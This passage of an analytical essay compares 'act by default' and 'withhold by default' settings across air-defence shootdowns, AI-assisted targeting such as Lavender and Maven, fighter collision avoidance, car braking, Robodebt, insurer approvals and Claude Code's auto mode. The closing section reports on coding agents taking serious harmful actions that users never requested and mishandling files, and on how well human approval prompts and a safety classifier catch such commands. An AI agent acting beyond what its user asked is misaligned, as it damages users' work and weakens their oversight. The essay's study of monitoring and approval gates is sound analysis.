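According to the final report of Iran's civil aviation authority, the unit had moved without realigning its equipment, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from the wrong direction. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the approval that the procedure required. Canada and Ukraine rejected Iran's account as incomplete, so these details may be unreliable. If they are right, the procedure was to withhold fire by default, but the launcher could fire without approval. A launcher that stayed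 locked until headquarters sent a code would have prevented this attack, but it would also have stopped the unit from defending itself whenever the link failed.

### Recent errors

Governments have published much less about cases from 2024 onward. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both crew members survived. The Navy's inquiry treated the shootdown as a mistaken decision by the ship's captain, so it belongs in the same category as the Vincennes case. The same month, Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijani airliner, which crashed, killing 38 people. President Putin later acknowledged that Russian missiles had exploded near the airliner, but Russia has not disclosed the launcher's mode.

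In early March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake. Origo's *Kiderült* (2026) reports that the US military's first account blamed Kuwaiti air defences and said all six crew members survived. Many people assumed a ground-based system was responsible, but sources later told the Wall Street Journal that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot may have hit all three, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers shortly before the shootdown, and the sky was full of aircraft, missiles and drones.

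The Congressional Research Service has since listed the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). If a pilot did fire, no launcher's default was involved, and the incident is one more human misidentification. Because that account changed, it is too early to draw conclusions about the newest case. US Central Command is investigating whether friendly fire brought down an F-16 that crashed in the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, according to *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (Political Wire, 2026). The pilot survived. Nobody has said publicly which weapon might have been responsible or what setting it was in.

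### Errors out of how many?

Automatic fire killed one person for certain and perhaps three, 37 people died on a ship whose gun was in stand-by, and 290 died after a human approved firing. These totals are nearly useless for ranking the settings, because they mostly reflect whether a fighter, a frigate or an airliner was hit, and they leave out how often each setting worked.

The best published figures are for Patriot in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight successful and one probably successful, and none of the missiles harmed coalition forces. Two more engagements destroyed friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and about 60 Patriot units were in the field, so the panel estimated that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

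| Compared with | Number | Share that the two wrongful engagements represent |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 0.005% |
| Possible observations of friendly aircraft | Millions | At most 0.0002% |

All three rows are correct, and an advocate can pick whichever suits the argument. The first is the most relevant to the choice of default because it comes closest to *q*, the probability that a target is valid. If *q* is nine out of eleven, or about 0.82, acting by default is better than withholding only if a false engagement is less than 4.5 times as bad as a missed one.

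Eleven cases are far too few to rely on, though. Even if they were independent, a 95% confidence interval for *q* would run from about 0.48 to 0.98, so the tolerable ratio of *F* to *M* could be anything from about 1 to about 40. That range would cover most of the positions people hold. The cost model also requires *q* for the cases that nobody answered, and the published record does not separate those from launches that a crew chose.

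The first row looks bad partly because Patriot had so few enemy targets. Coalition aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every Iraqi ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. For 99% of its engagements to be valid in those conditions, Patriot could have made only one false engagement in about 450,000 sorties. The same software would have a much better *q* against a mass missile attack with few friendly aircraft in the air, which is the situation the Defense Science Board thought the automatic protocol suited. Patriot's record over Iraq is therefore weak evidence against using the automatic protocol in such an attack.

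The nine successes include only ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was supposed to defend, so they also leave out some failures. Patriot could not handle low-flying Iraqi cruise missiles, according to an analysis by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information that *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) describes.

Patriot's successes in the 1991 Gulf War are disputed. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long argument between the Army, which carried out two official studies, and two MIT scientists who analysed the engagements themselves. Nobody disputes that Patriot failed at Dhahran, where a Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers after a software timing error made the radar look in the wrong place. The system never displayed a target, so the crew had nothing to approve or veto.

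The count also omits near misses. The Register quotes a witness who remembered a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting in during the 2003 war and shouting "Don't shoot!" Hawley heard similar stories from 1991. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American drone it had failed to identify, and both missed. A full count would include this false engagement even though no aircraft was lost.

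Missed engagements may be even harder to see. When a Patriot destroys a British aircraft, investigators know at once that a friendly weapon was responsible. If an enemy missile gets through, people reasonably blame the enemy, and an inquiry may never ask whether a different setting would have stopped it. The Stark received that scrutiny because the attack happened outside a declared war zone and the ship had not fired at all. This difference in visibility probably makes acting by default look worse than it is, relative to withholding. But armed forces also have little reason to publish false engagements that hit nobody on their own side, so the size of the bias is unknown.

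The Red Sea campaign could eventually supply better data. American ships there have engaged several hundred drones and missiles since late 2023, with one confirmed loss of a friendly aircraft. Comparing the defaults would require knowing which engagements were automatic and how many proposed engagements the crews rejected, but the Navy has not published this information.

### What the armed forces changed

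The largest change after the 2003 shootdowns was a switch to withholding by default. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Patriot units launched no more missiles and shot down no more friendly aircraft. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles either, so the new rule never stopped Patriot from intercepting one. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

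The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted the identification system repaired, and was puzzled that nobody had done so after exercises had repeatedly shown that it performed poorly. Britain decided to check every aircraft's transponder after take-off and to modify the Tornado so that the cockpit would warn of every type of failure. These measures address the doubt about identity and would help under either default. They have not removed the problem everywhere. In 2026, investigators in Kuwait were again asking whether identification systems had worked.

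The Army added a further check before engagements and used scenarios like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not substantially lengthen training. There has been little evaluation of these changes. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, records a user trial of later Patriot software from May 2012 to January 2013, and Hawley notes that the errors in tests of Patriot upgrades resembled those of 2003. Such a trial can show that errors persist, but not whether they have become rarer, unless someone ran the same scenarios on the old system.

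The Navy did somewhat better after the Vincennes. It funded a long research programme on decisions under stress, whose scientists built new displays and tested them with experienced officers in simulated encounters with ambiguous aircraft. They reported that the displays helped. The experiments tested whether better information helped the person deciding whether to fire, but they did not vary what the ship would do if that person gave no answer.

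## Does approval still restrain a system that proposes hundreds of targets?

Officers who plan strikes on buildings and people seldom have to decide as quickly as an air-defence crew, yet their software can propose more targets in a day than they can properly check. Such software withholds by default, but critics argue that approval at this pace is a formality. They mostly cite the Israeli military's use of Gospel and Lavender in Gaza and the American military's use of the Maven Smart System against Iran in 2026.

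### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) nominates buildings and other sites that militants may be using, and Lavender nominates people. A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families, according to The Conversation.

In November 2023 the Israeli military described Gospel on its website as a way to produce targets quickly and recommend them to a human analyst. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until January 2023, had already told an interviewer that its targeting "machine" produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, whereas the military had previously produced about 50 a year. He said the military attacked half of the machine's targets.

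Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from testimony. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, Abraham (2024) interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. They said that Lavender marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants, and that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists without having to check why the software had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source, in a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, said the human role was often that of a "rubber stamp". This officer reported normally spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure that the target was a man.

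Abraham's sources said the reported 10% error rate came from an army check of several hundred randomly chosen names, so it applies to Lavender's nominations before any officer reviewed them. Checking that the target was male would have caught few of these errors, because a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone would have passed.

The Israeli military disputes this account. In April 2024 it told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported the military's position that the computer's output is only advisory and people still make the key decisions.

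Some of the disagreement may arise because the military described what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did, and both descriptions could be accurate. But the two sides also contradict each other on whether Lavender judged who was a militant, and nobody outside the military has examined the records that could settle it. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) caution in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that it is hard to establish what role such software played in a particular attack without privileged access.

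The officer who mentioned spending 20 seconds on each target also told Abraham about handling dozens of targets a day. At that pace, sixty targets take 20 minutes. Unless other duties filled the rest of the shift, the officer had time for longer reviews, and the reviews were short because the army did not ask for more. If so, adding reviewers would have made little difference.

### What Maven did in the war with Iran

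Palantir builds the Maven Smart System for the Pentagon, which uses it to view intelligence from many sources on a single map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite and drone pictures. A user can select one, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack in the same program.

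Maven also includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps operators use Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. According to CSIS, language models in Maven answer analysts' questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The Decoder summarises press accounts in which Maven as a whole suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates, ranked them, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for strikes.

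The accounts are consistent if other components produced the nominations and Claude helped people work with them. But an interface can also make recommendations. In a Palantir demonstration from 2023, an analyst asked an AI assistant for possible courses of action and then advanced parts of the plan from the same screen. Neither the Pentagon nor the companies have published enough to show how staff used Claude during the war.

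American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures quoted by Al-Monitor (2026). In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is a large gain in output per person, but it doesn't show how many bad targets either group would have caught.

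People still had several chances to stop a strike. In the process that Defense One describes, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use it to write orders for the units. US policy requires humans to select all targets. RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said people would always decide what to shoot and when, while AI tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days.

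### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. By March a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The fullest account of the later inquiry is a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials involved in the inquiry. The Pentagon has not released its findings.

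The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images suggest that it was fully walled off by 2017, and one from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility.

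The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018. The imagery may have been older than reported or too poor to show the changes, or the officials may have misread it.

Staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day. It then passed every review. The default for when reviewers don't respond played no part, because everyone whose consent the process required gave it.

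The school's label in the database was wrong before Maven processed it, and former officials blamed humans rather than AI, according to Military Times. No one has published a finding that AI chose the school or mistook it for a barracks. But the officials involved in the inquiry named overreliance on AI as one contributing failure, along with old intelligence, rushed planning and cuts to civilian-protection staff. They said some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

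If the officials are right, staff assumed the data was sound because there was no warning, although the supplier had not agreed to provide such warnings. Adding approval steps is a poor remedy for this kind of automation bias, since every reviewer can make the same assumption.

The process also let a target go ahead by default if civilian-harm specialists gave no answer, because their reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory. After the cuts, Central Command's team of specialists had one member instead of ten, and nobody from the team reviewed the school. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

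A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, had not adequately verified it, and had acted recklessly. The mission also rejected the idea that the missiles were meant for the neighbouring base, according to *UN Report* (2026). The Pentagon officials' account does not mention the alleged commander, although a wrong label and a wrong tip could both have contributed. In both accounts, the attackers aimed at the building they hit and were wrong about what it was.

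### Is approval a formality?

The first argument against relying on approval is that reviewers have too little time for each target. An essay in War on the Rocks divides a day by 1,000 strikes and gets roughly 86 seconds per decision. That calculation is too simple because it assumes a single queue and no review before the day of the attack. If ten teams had each spent 50 hours on the list beforehand, every target could have had half an hour. Nobody has published the true figure. According to the Pentagon officials, however, the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault cut the time for finalising targets, and Maven reduced much of the work of preparing lists from hours to minutes.

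Reviewers may also have no independent information. Villar argues this in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, a response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons. Villar objects that such terms treat human authorisation as the main safeguard. She argues that the software selects the features it has found relevant, combines them into a target profile and presents that profile as ready for attack. The person approving it never sees the surrounding circumstances, which the law requires them to judge, so their consent is only "nominal input". She has no such objection to software that displays intelligence and leaves people to work out what is a target.

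Villar's argument is strong when a reviewer sees only a name and a score, but weaker when the reviewer can open the evidence behind a nomination, or evidence the software never used. A recent satellite image would have let someone at Central Command recognise a school regardless of its database entry. The argument's strength therefore depends on whether reviewers have such material and use it, which can differ between two units with the same software.

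Pressure for output discourages reviewers from checking targets. Abraham's sources described superiors who kept demanding more targets, and the American staff had a deadline for the opening attack. Refusing a target also tends to be harder on the reviewer than approving one, because an officer who refuses has to justify the decision to people who want the strike, while one who approves a bad target shares the blame with analysts, lawyers and a software supplier. The War on the Rocks essay points out that commanders risk their careers and possibly their liberty if they get it wrong. That risk is an incentive to be careful only if someone investigates and the result has consequences.

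Even when an officer approves every target, the attacks still depend on that approval, so they stop if headquarters loses power or the commander calls a halt. But the approval step no longer protects any particular person on the list.

### Earlier checks and human mistakes

Defenders of these systems reply that accounts of the last 20 seconds leave out the days before. If an analyst has spent three hours on a file and a lawyer another thirty minutes, a quick signature may be reasonable. The reply is fair, and press accounts seldom describe the earlier stages in detail, but it holds only if those stages worked. Abraham's sources said that nobody had to examine the raw intelligence, and the school in Minab went through a many-stage process.

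People also choose wrong targets without AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American intelligence officers mistook it for their intended target and database checks missed the error. In August 2021 an American drone strike on a misidentified target in Kabul killed ten civilians. Minab is similar enough to Belgrade that preventing such errors clearly takes more than better software.

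The comparison doesn't settle much about pace, however. The American military reported hitting 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the war, according to Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي*, a summary of an article in The Atlantic. If one approved target in 1,000 is wrong, with or without AI, 13 of those targets would have been wrong. A force that could strike only a tenth as many would have hit one or two wrong targets. Software that makes targeting ten times as fast therefore has to cut the error rate to a tenth to keep the number of wrongful attacks the same, unless the faster campaign replaces a longer one.

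By collecting data automatically, Maven could in principle give staff time to examine each target far more carefully. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Judging by the exercises and the first day of the war, the American military has used much of the time saved to work with fewer people and strike more targets.

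AI may also find mistakes that people miss. After Minab, Palantir added a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tool had already caught some anomalies. The War on the Rocks essay proposes an AI "red team" that would continuously challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

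Such a tool needs information that the nomination did not use. At Minab, a tool that searched only the main database would have found the same wrong label, but one with access to the analyst's 2019 note might have stopped the strike. A better tool could also lead people to trust the absence of a flag more than they did with Maven. As a precaution, reviewers could examine a random sample of the targets that the tool does not flag.

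### How to tell whether a gate works

The *rejection rate*, the share of proposals that reviewers refuse, limits how many bad proposals approval can stop. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are bad and reviewers refuse only 10, at least 90 bad ones get through. A low rate may still be acceptable if earlier stages have already removed most of the errors, so the rate means little without an audit of how many bad proposals reach reviewers.

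A higher rejection rate can also mislead. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are bad. A careful reviewer rejects 80 of them and wrongly rejects 20 good ones. A careless reviewer rejects every tenth proposal without reading it and catches about 10 bad ones. Both reject 10% of the proposals and approve 900 targets, but the careful reviewer approves 20 bad targets and the careless reviewer approves about 90.

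Supervisors can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by adding known-bad proposals to the queue. These seeds have to resemble real mistakes, such as a school that the database lists as a barracks, and supervisors also need some known good targets to measure wrongful refusals. One test is not enough, because a unit that caught 24 of 30 bad seeds would have a measured detection rate of 80%, but a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. In wartime, a separate lock would have to prevent an attack on a seeded target even if a reviewer approved it. Exercises are safer, although people may be more alert when they expect a test.

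The time spent on each case helps explain a poor result. An average can hide rushed reviews, because one three-hour review and a hundred 20-second reviews average about two minutes. Supervisors should look at the shortest reviews and check whether people take longer over difficult cases. Reviewers who spend the same 20 seconds on a tank in open desert and on a house in a city are probably not weighing the difference.

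The records should also show whether reviewers looked at evidence that had not contributed to the nomination, and the date of the newest image, which might have been the most useful information on the screen in the Minab case.

Freedom to refuse is the hardest to measure. An army could track how often superiors overrule a refusal or pass the target to a more willing officer, and whether officers who often refuse receive worse assignments. Anonymous surveys would help, since these records would miss officers who have learned not to refuse. The army should also check that refusing takes no more steps on the screen than approving.

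| Measure | Lavender | Maven in the war with Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | No known figure | No known figure |
| Time per case | About 20 seconds, according to one anonymous officer | No known figure for reviews |
| Seeded errors caught | No known figure | No known figure |
| Evidence beyond the system's own | Officers say they did not have to examine raw intelligence; the military says analysts examine each target independently | An analyst's note existed, but outside the main database |
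| Freedom to refuse | Officers describe pressure for more targets | Unknown |

Neither military appears to publish any of these measures regularly. Kochavi's remark that Israel attacked half of the proposed targets comes closest to a rejection rate, but an army may also leave a target alone because it lacks aircraft or is saving the target for later. American briefings early in the war mostly gave the number of targets struck and the equipment used, and the Pentagon cited operational security when reporters asked for more.

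Some secrecy is justified because an enemy who learned how often reviewers miss decoys could exploit that knowledge. This risk is a reason to give detection rates to a legislative committee in private, but a much weaker reason to withhold an overall rejection rate or the typical review length once a campaign is over.

Congress has so far concentrated on one case, the strike on the school in Minab. Pentagon officials intended to hold back the report on it until after the midterm elections in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and draft defence bills in both chambers would compel its release. The full report could show who approved the school as a target and what they saw when they approved it, but finding out how often reviewers refused a target would require the records of the other 13,000.

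## When is withholding the more harmful default in civil systems?

Armed forces publish little about how often their defaults go wrong. Regulators, courts and companies have published far more about civil and protective systems, and their records help test the common idea that a machine is safest when it does nothing until a person approves. The clearest counterexample is a device on fighter aircraft that is designed to save the pilot and is not a weapon.

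### An aircraft that pulls up by itself

A pilot who is distracted, disoriented or unconscious can fly a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot can override this maneuver but doesn't have to do anything to trigger it. The system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path, according to the Air Force Test Center's *F-35 Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology*.

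The system waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low and towards hills on purpose. A *nuisance activation* is one that interrupts a pilot who would have avoided the ground anyway. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft. An unexpected pull-up could ruin an attack run or throw the aircraft towards another one in the formation, and pilots who experienced many of them would probably switch the system off.

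*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) states the requirement mathematically. An activation is nuisance-free only if at least one control input has to reach its permitted maximum before the aircraft passes closest to the ground. If a gentler manoeuvre would have been enough, the system intervened too early.

Waiting also makes a pilot's failure to respond stronger evidence that the pilot is incapacitated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft is ten seconds from a hillside on 1,000 occasions, and the pilot is unconscious on one of them. A system that acted at ten seconds would be right once in 1,000 times. If 998 of the 999 alert pilots turn away before the last possible moment, a system that waits until then acts only twice and is right once. In the cost model, *q* has risen from 0.001 to 0.5. That is easily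 enough to justify acting, because an unnecessary intervention causes an unwanted jolt, while a missed one causes a death.

Two incidents over Nevada in 2020 show the harm that withholding would have caused. In January an F-16 pilot lost consciousness at 15,800 feet, and the system took over about 2,600 feet above the ground. In July another pilot passed out at 17,000 feet, and the system took over at about 4,000. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, but the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that their own actions would have come too late (*Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*). An approval gate would not have helped them, much as a manual setting would not have helped the Stark while the gun's operator was away.

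The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because its count is more recent. Both count only successes, and a full comparison would subtract any harm from unwanted activations. Still, the Nevada cases leave little doubt that acting is the better default here.

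### Cars that brake

Road traffic offers a more direct comparison, because carmakers have sold both defaults. Some cars only warn the driver of a collision ahead, while others also brake if the driver does not.

In *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2017), Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared crash rates for cars with and without these systems. Cars with only a warning rear-ended other vehicles 27% less often than similar cars with neither system, and cars with both a warning and automatic braking did so 50% less often. The gap was wider for crashes with injuries, with reductions of 20% and 56%. Carmakers did not assign the equipment at random, so some of the difference may come from the cars or their buyers.

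Newer systems seem to do slightly better. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with the US government, estimated in 2025 that automatic braking reduced such crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023.

Automatic braking also moves some of the risk to other people. Cicchino found that cars with both functions were 20% more likely to be struck from behind. Some of those stops were presumably correct, but a car can also brake when it doesn't need to. By April 2024 the US road-safety regulator had linked 47 crashes and 93 injuries to reports of unexpected braking among about three million Hondas. The regulator's 2024 rule on emergency braking includes two tests for such errors. In one, a car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other, it drives between two parked cars. A car fails if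 the system adds more than a quarter of a *g* of braking.

So acting by default causes harm on the road, and the driver behind, who may be the one hurt, cannot override the system. The benefit still looks much larger than the harm.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran Robodebt, a scheme that claimed money back from people who had received welfare benefits. It also acted when people did not respond, but the results were very different.

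The scheme compared the income people declared each fortnight with the yearly figure their employers gave the tax office. If the two did not match, the agency asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient gave no adequate explanation, the software spread the yearly income evenly over the period the employer had named, often the whole year, and treated any resulting excess as an overpayment. But Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

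A simplified example shows how averaging created debts that people did not owe. Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$100 in a fortnight. A woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in all, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13, with no earnings. She has declared everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those she didn't work. At that income, her benefit would have been A$450 lower in each fortnight she claimed it, so the software calculates a debt of A$5,850. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, for a total of A$6,435.

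To stop this, she would have had to produce evidence of her earnings from up to five years earlier, though the agency's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Officials had previously checked files and asked employers for details in about 20,000 cases a year. By late 2016 the automated scheme was sending 20,000 notices a week, according to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The officials who designed the letters deliberately left out the responsible division's telephone number so that recipients would have to respond online.

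Only about 40% of people made contact during the 2015 pilots. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. By late January 2017 the agency had used averaging to raise debts against 76% of the people in the online scheme, or 99,404 recipients. Some of them had responded and correctly confirmed the yearly figure, without any warning that the software would then average it.

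An alert fighter pilot almost always responds when flying toward a hillside, so a lack of response is strong evidence of an emergency. But when someone who has moved house doesn't respond, that isn't evidence that they owe a debt. The government also had no urgent need to act, since it could have asked the employers and waited for an answer.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found the scheme unfair and unlawful. Lawyers in the social services department had pointed out in 2014, before the scheme began, that it conflicted with the law, but the government did not abandon debts based solely on income averaging until November 2019. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Refunds could not undo the years of distress, and the inquiry's overview mentions press reports of a young man's suicide.

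The outside checks also failed. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, accepted that the scheme followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared the four other people it investigated.

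One of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations would reverse the default by stopping the agency from starting or continuing to recover a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows it. This would help only people who know about the debt. Those who never received the letter would need a further rule, such as one requiring the agency to have evidence of fortnightly earnings before it raises any debt.

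### When an insurer has to approve treatment

American health insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning they must approve a drug or treatment before paying for it. A patient who can't afford to pay must wait for treatment until the insurer agrees.

The best evidence on the effect of this default comes from Medicare, the US insurance programme for older and disabled people. The government assigns many low-income members to drug plans at random, and the plans require authorisation for different drugs. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues, 2023) used this random assignment to show that members used a drug 26.8% less when their plan required authorisation for it. About half of the deterred patients took a related drug instead, and the other half took nothing.

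Withholding also cut drug spending by about $96 per person a year, against roughly $10 in paperwork costs. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues judged that the savings probably exceeded what the lost prescriptions were worth to patients. But they inferred the drugs' value from patients' own choices, and patients often don't know how much a drug is protecting them. The study is strong evidence that the default changes treatment, but weaker evidence about whether patients were worse off.

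Refusals are a separate problem. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that private Medicare Advantage plans refused about 6% of requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and the plans overturned about 82% of those they reconsidered. By contrast, the health department's inspector general (2022) found that only 13% of the refused requests in a random sample from one week in 2019 met Medicare's coverage rules. The random sample is the better guide to how often the plans were wrong, because people presumably appeal when they have a strong case, and they may add documents that the insurer had not seen. The appeals mainly show that a patient who objects has a good chance of success.

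American rules differ on what happens when an insurer does not decide in time whether to cover a treatment. If a Medicare Advantage plan misses its deadline, federal regulations treat the delay as a refusal, which leaves the patient without treatment but with a right to appeal. A 2022 Michigan law treats silence from the insurers it covers as approval, so a slow insurer has to pay.

Whether an insurer that denies a claim is withholding or acting depends on the starting point. The insurer may say it is only declining to pay, while a patient who has paid premiums for years may think it is taking away something she already owns. Robodebt can also be described either way, because the agency recovered debts from current recipients by reducing their payments. An official could have made the scheme sound cautious by calling this "withholding payment until the recipient proves her income".

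The silence test still works if one first identifies the step and the people it affects. In prior authorisation, if nobody decides, the insurer keeps the money and the patient goes without treatment. The insurer sets the default and gains from delay, so it has little reason to speed up decisions. By contrast, Auto GCAS serves the same pilot who would be harmed by a wrong default.

### Agents that ask before every step

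Software agents raise a milder version of the problem. Anthropic's Claude Code writes and runs programs on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes how, when the company introduced "auto mode" as an option, the standard setting still asked for approval before every file change and command. If the developer was away, the agent had to wait for that approval before continuing.

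In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. An AI model now checks each proposed action and allows it unless it classifies the action as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of permission prompts.

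That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But Anthropic also ran a test with seeded errors, a kind of test that neither military in the targeting cases appears to have published. An outside firm hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

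The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier had allowed, and they approved 800 that it had blocked. Requiring approval from both the classifier and these testers would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 that the classifier stopped alone, raising the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

The study's results warrant caution, partly because Anthropic sells the product and gains when it runs for longer without a person. The testers were also not protecting their own files. The study measured how often the classifier missed harmful commands, but Anthropic does not say how many harmless ones it blocked in the test. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 harmful commands.

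Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker still. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people choose the mode themselves and may use manual approval for riskier work, which could explain the difference.

Constant prompts can also lead people to turn the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 80 in which the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit,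 fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The problem resembles nuisance activations in a cockpit, but here the nuisance is too many requests for approval.

Developers were already moving from approving steps to watching and interrupting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic analysis in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They may have supervised more actively, or an agent running freely may have given them more to interrupt.

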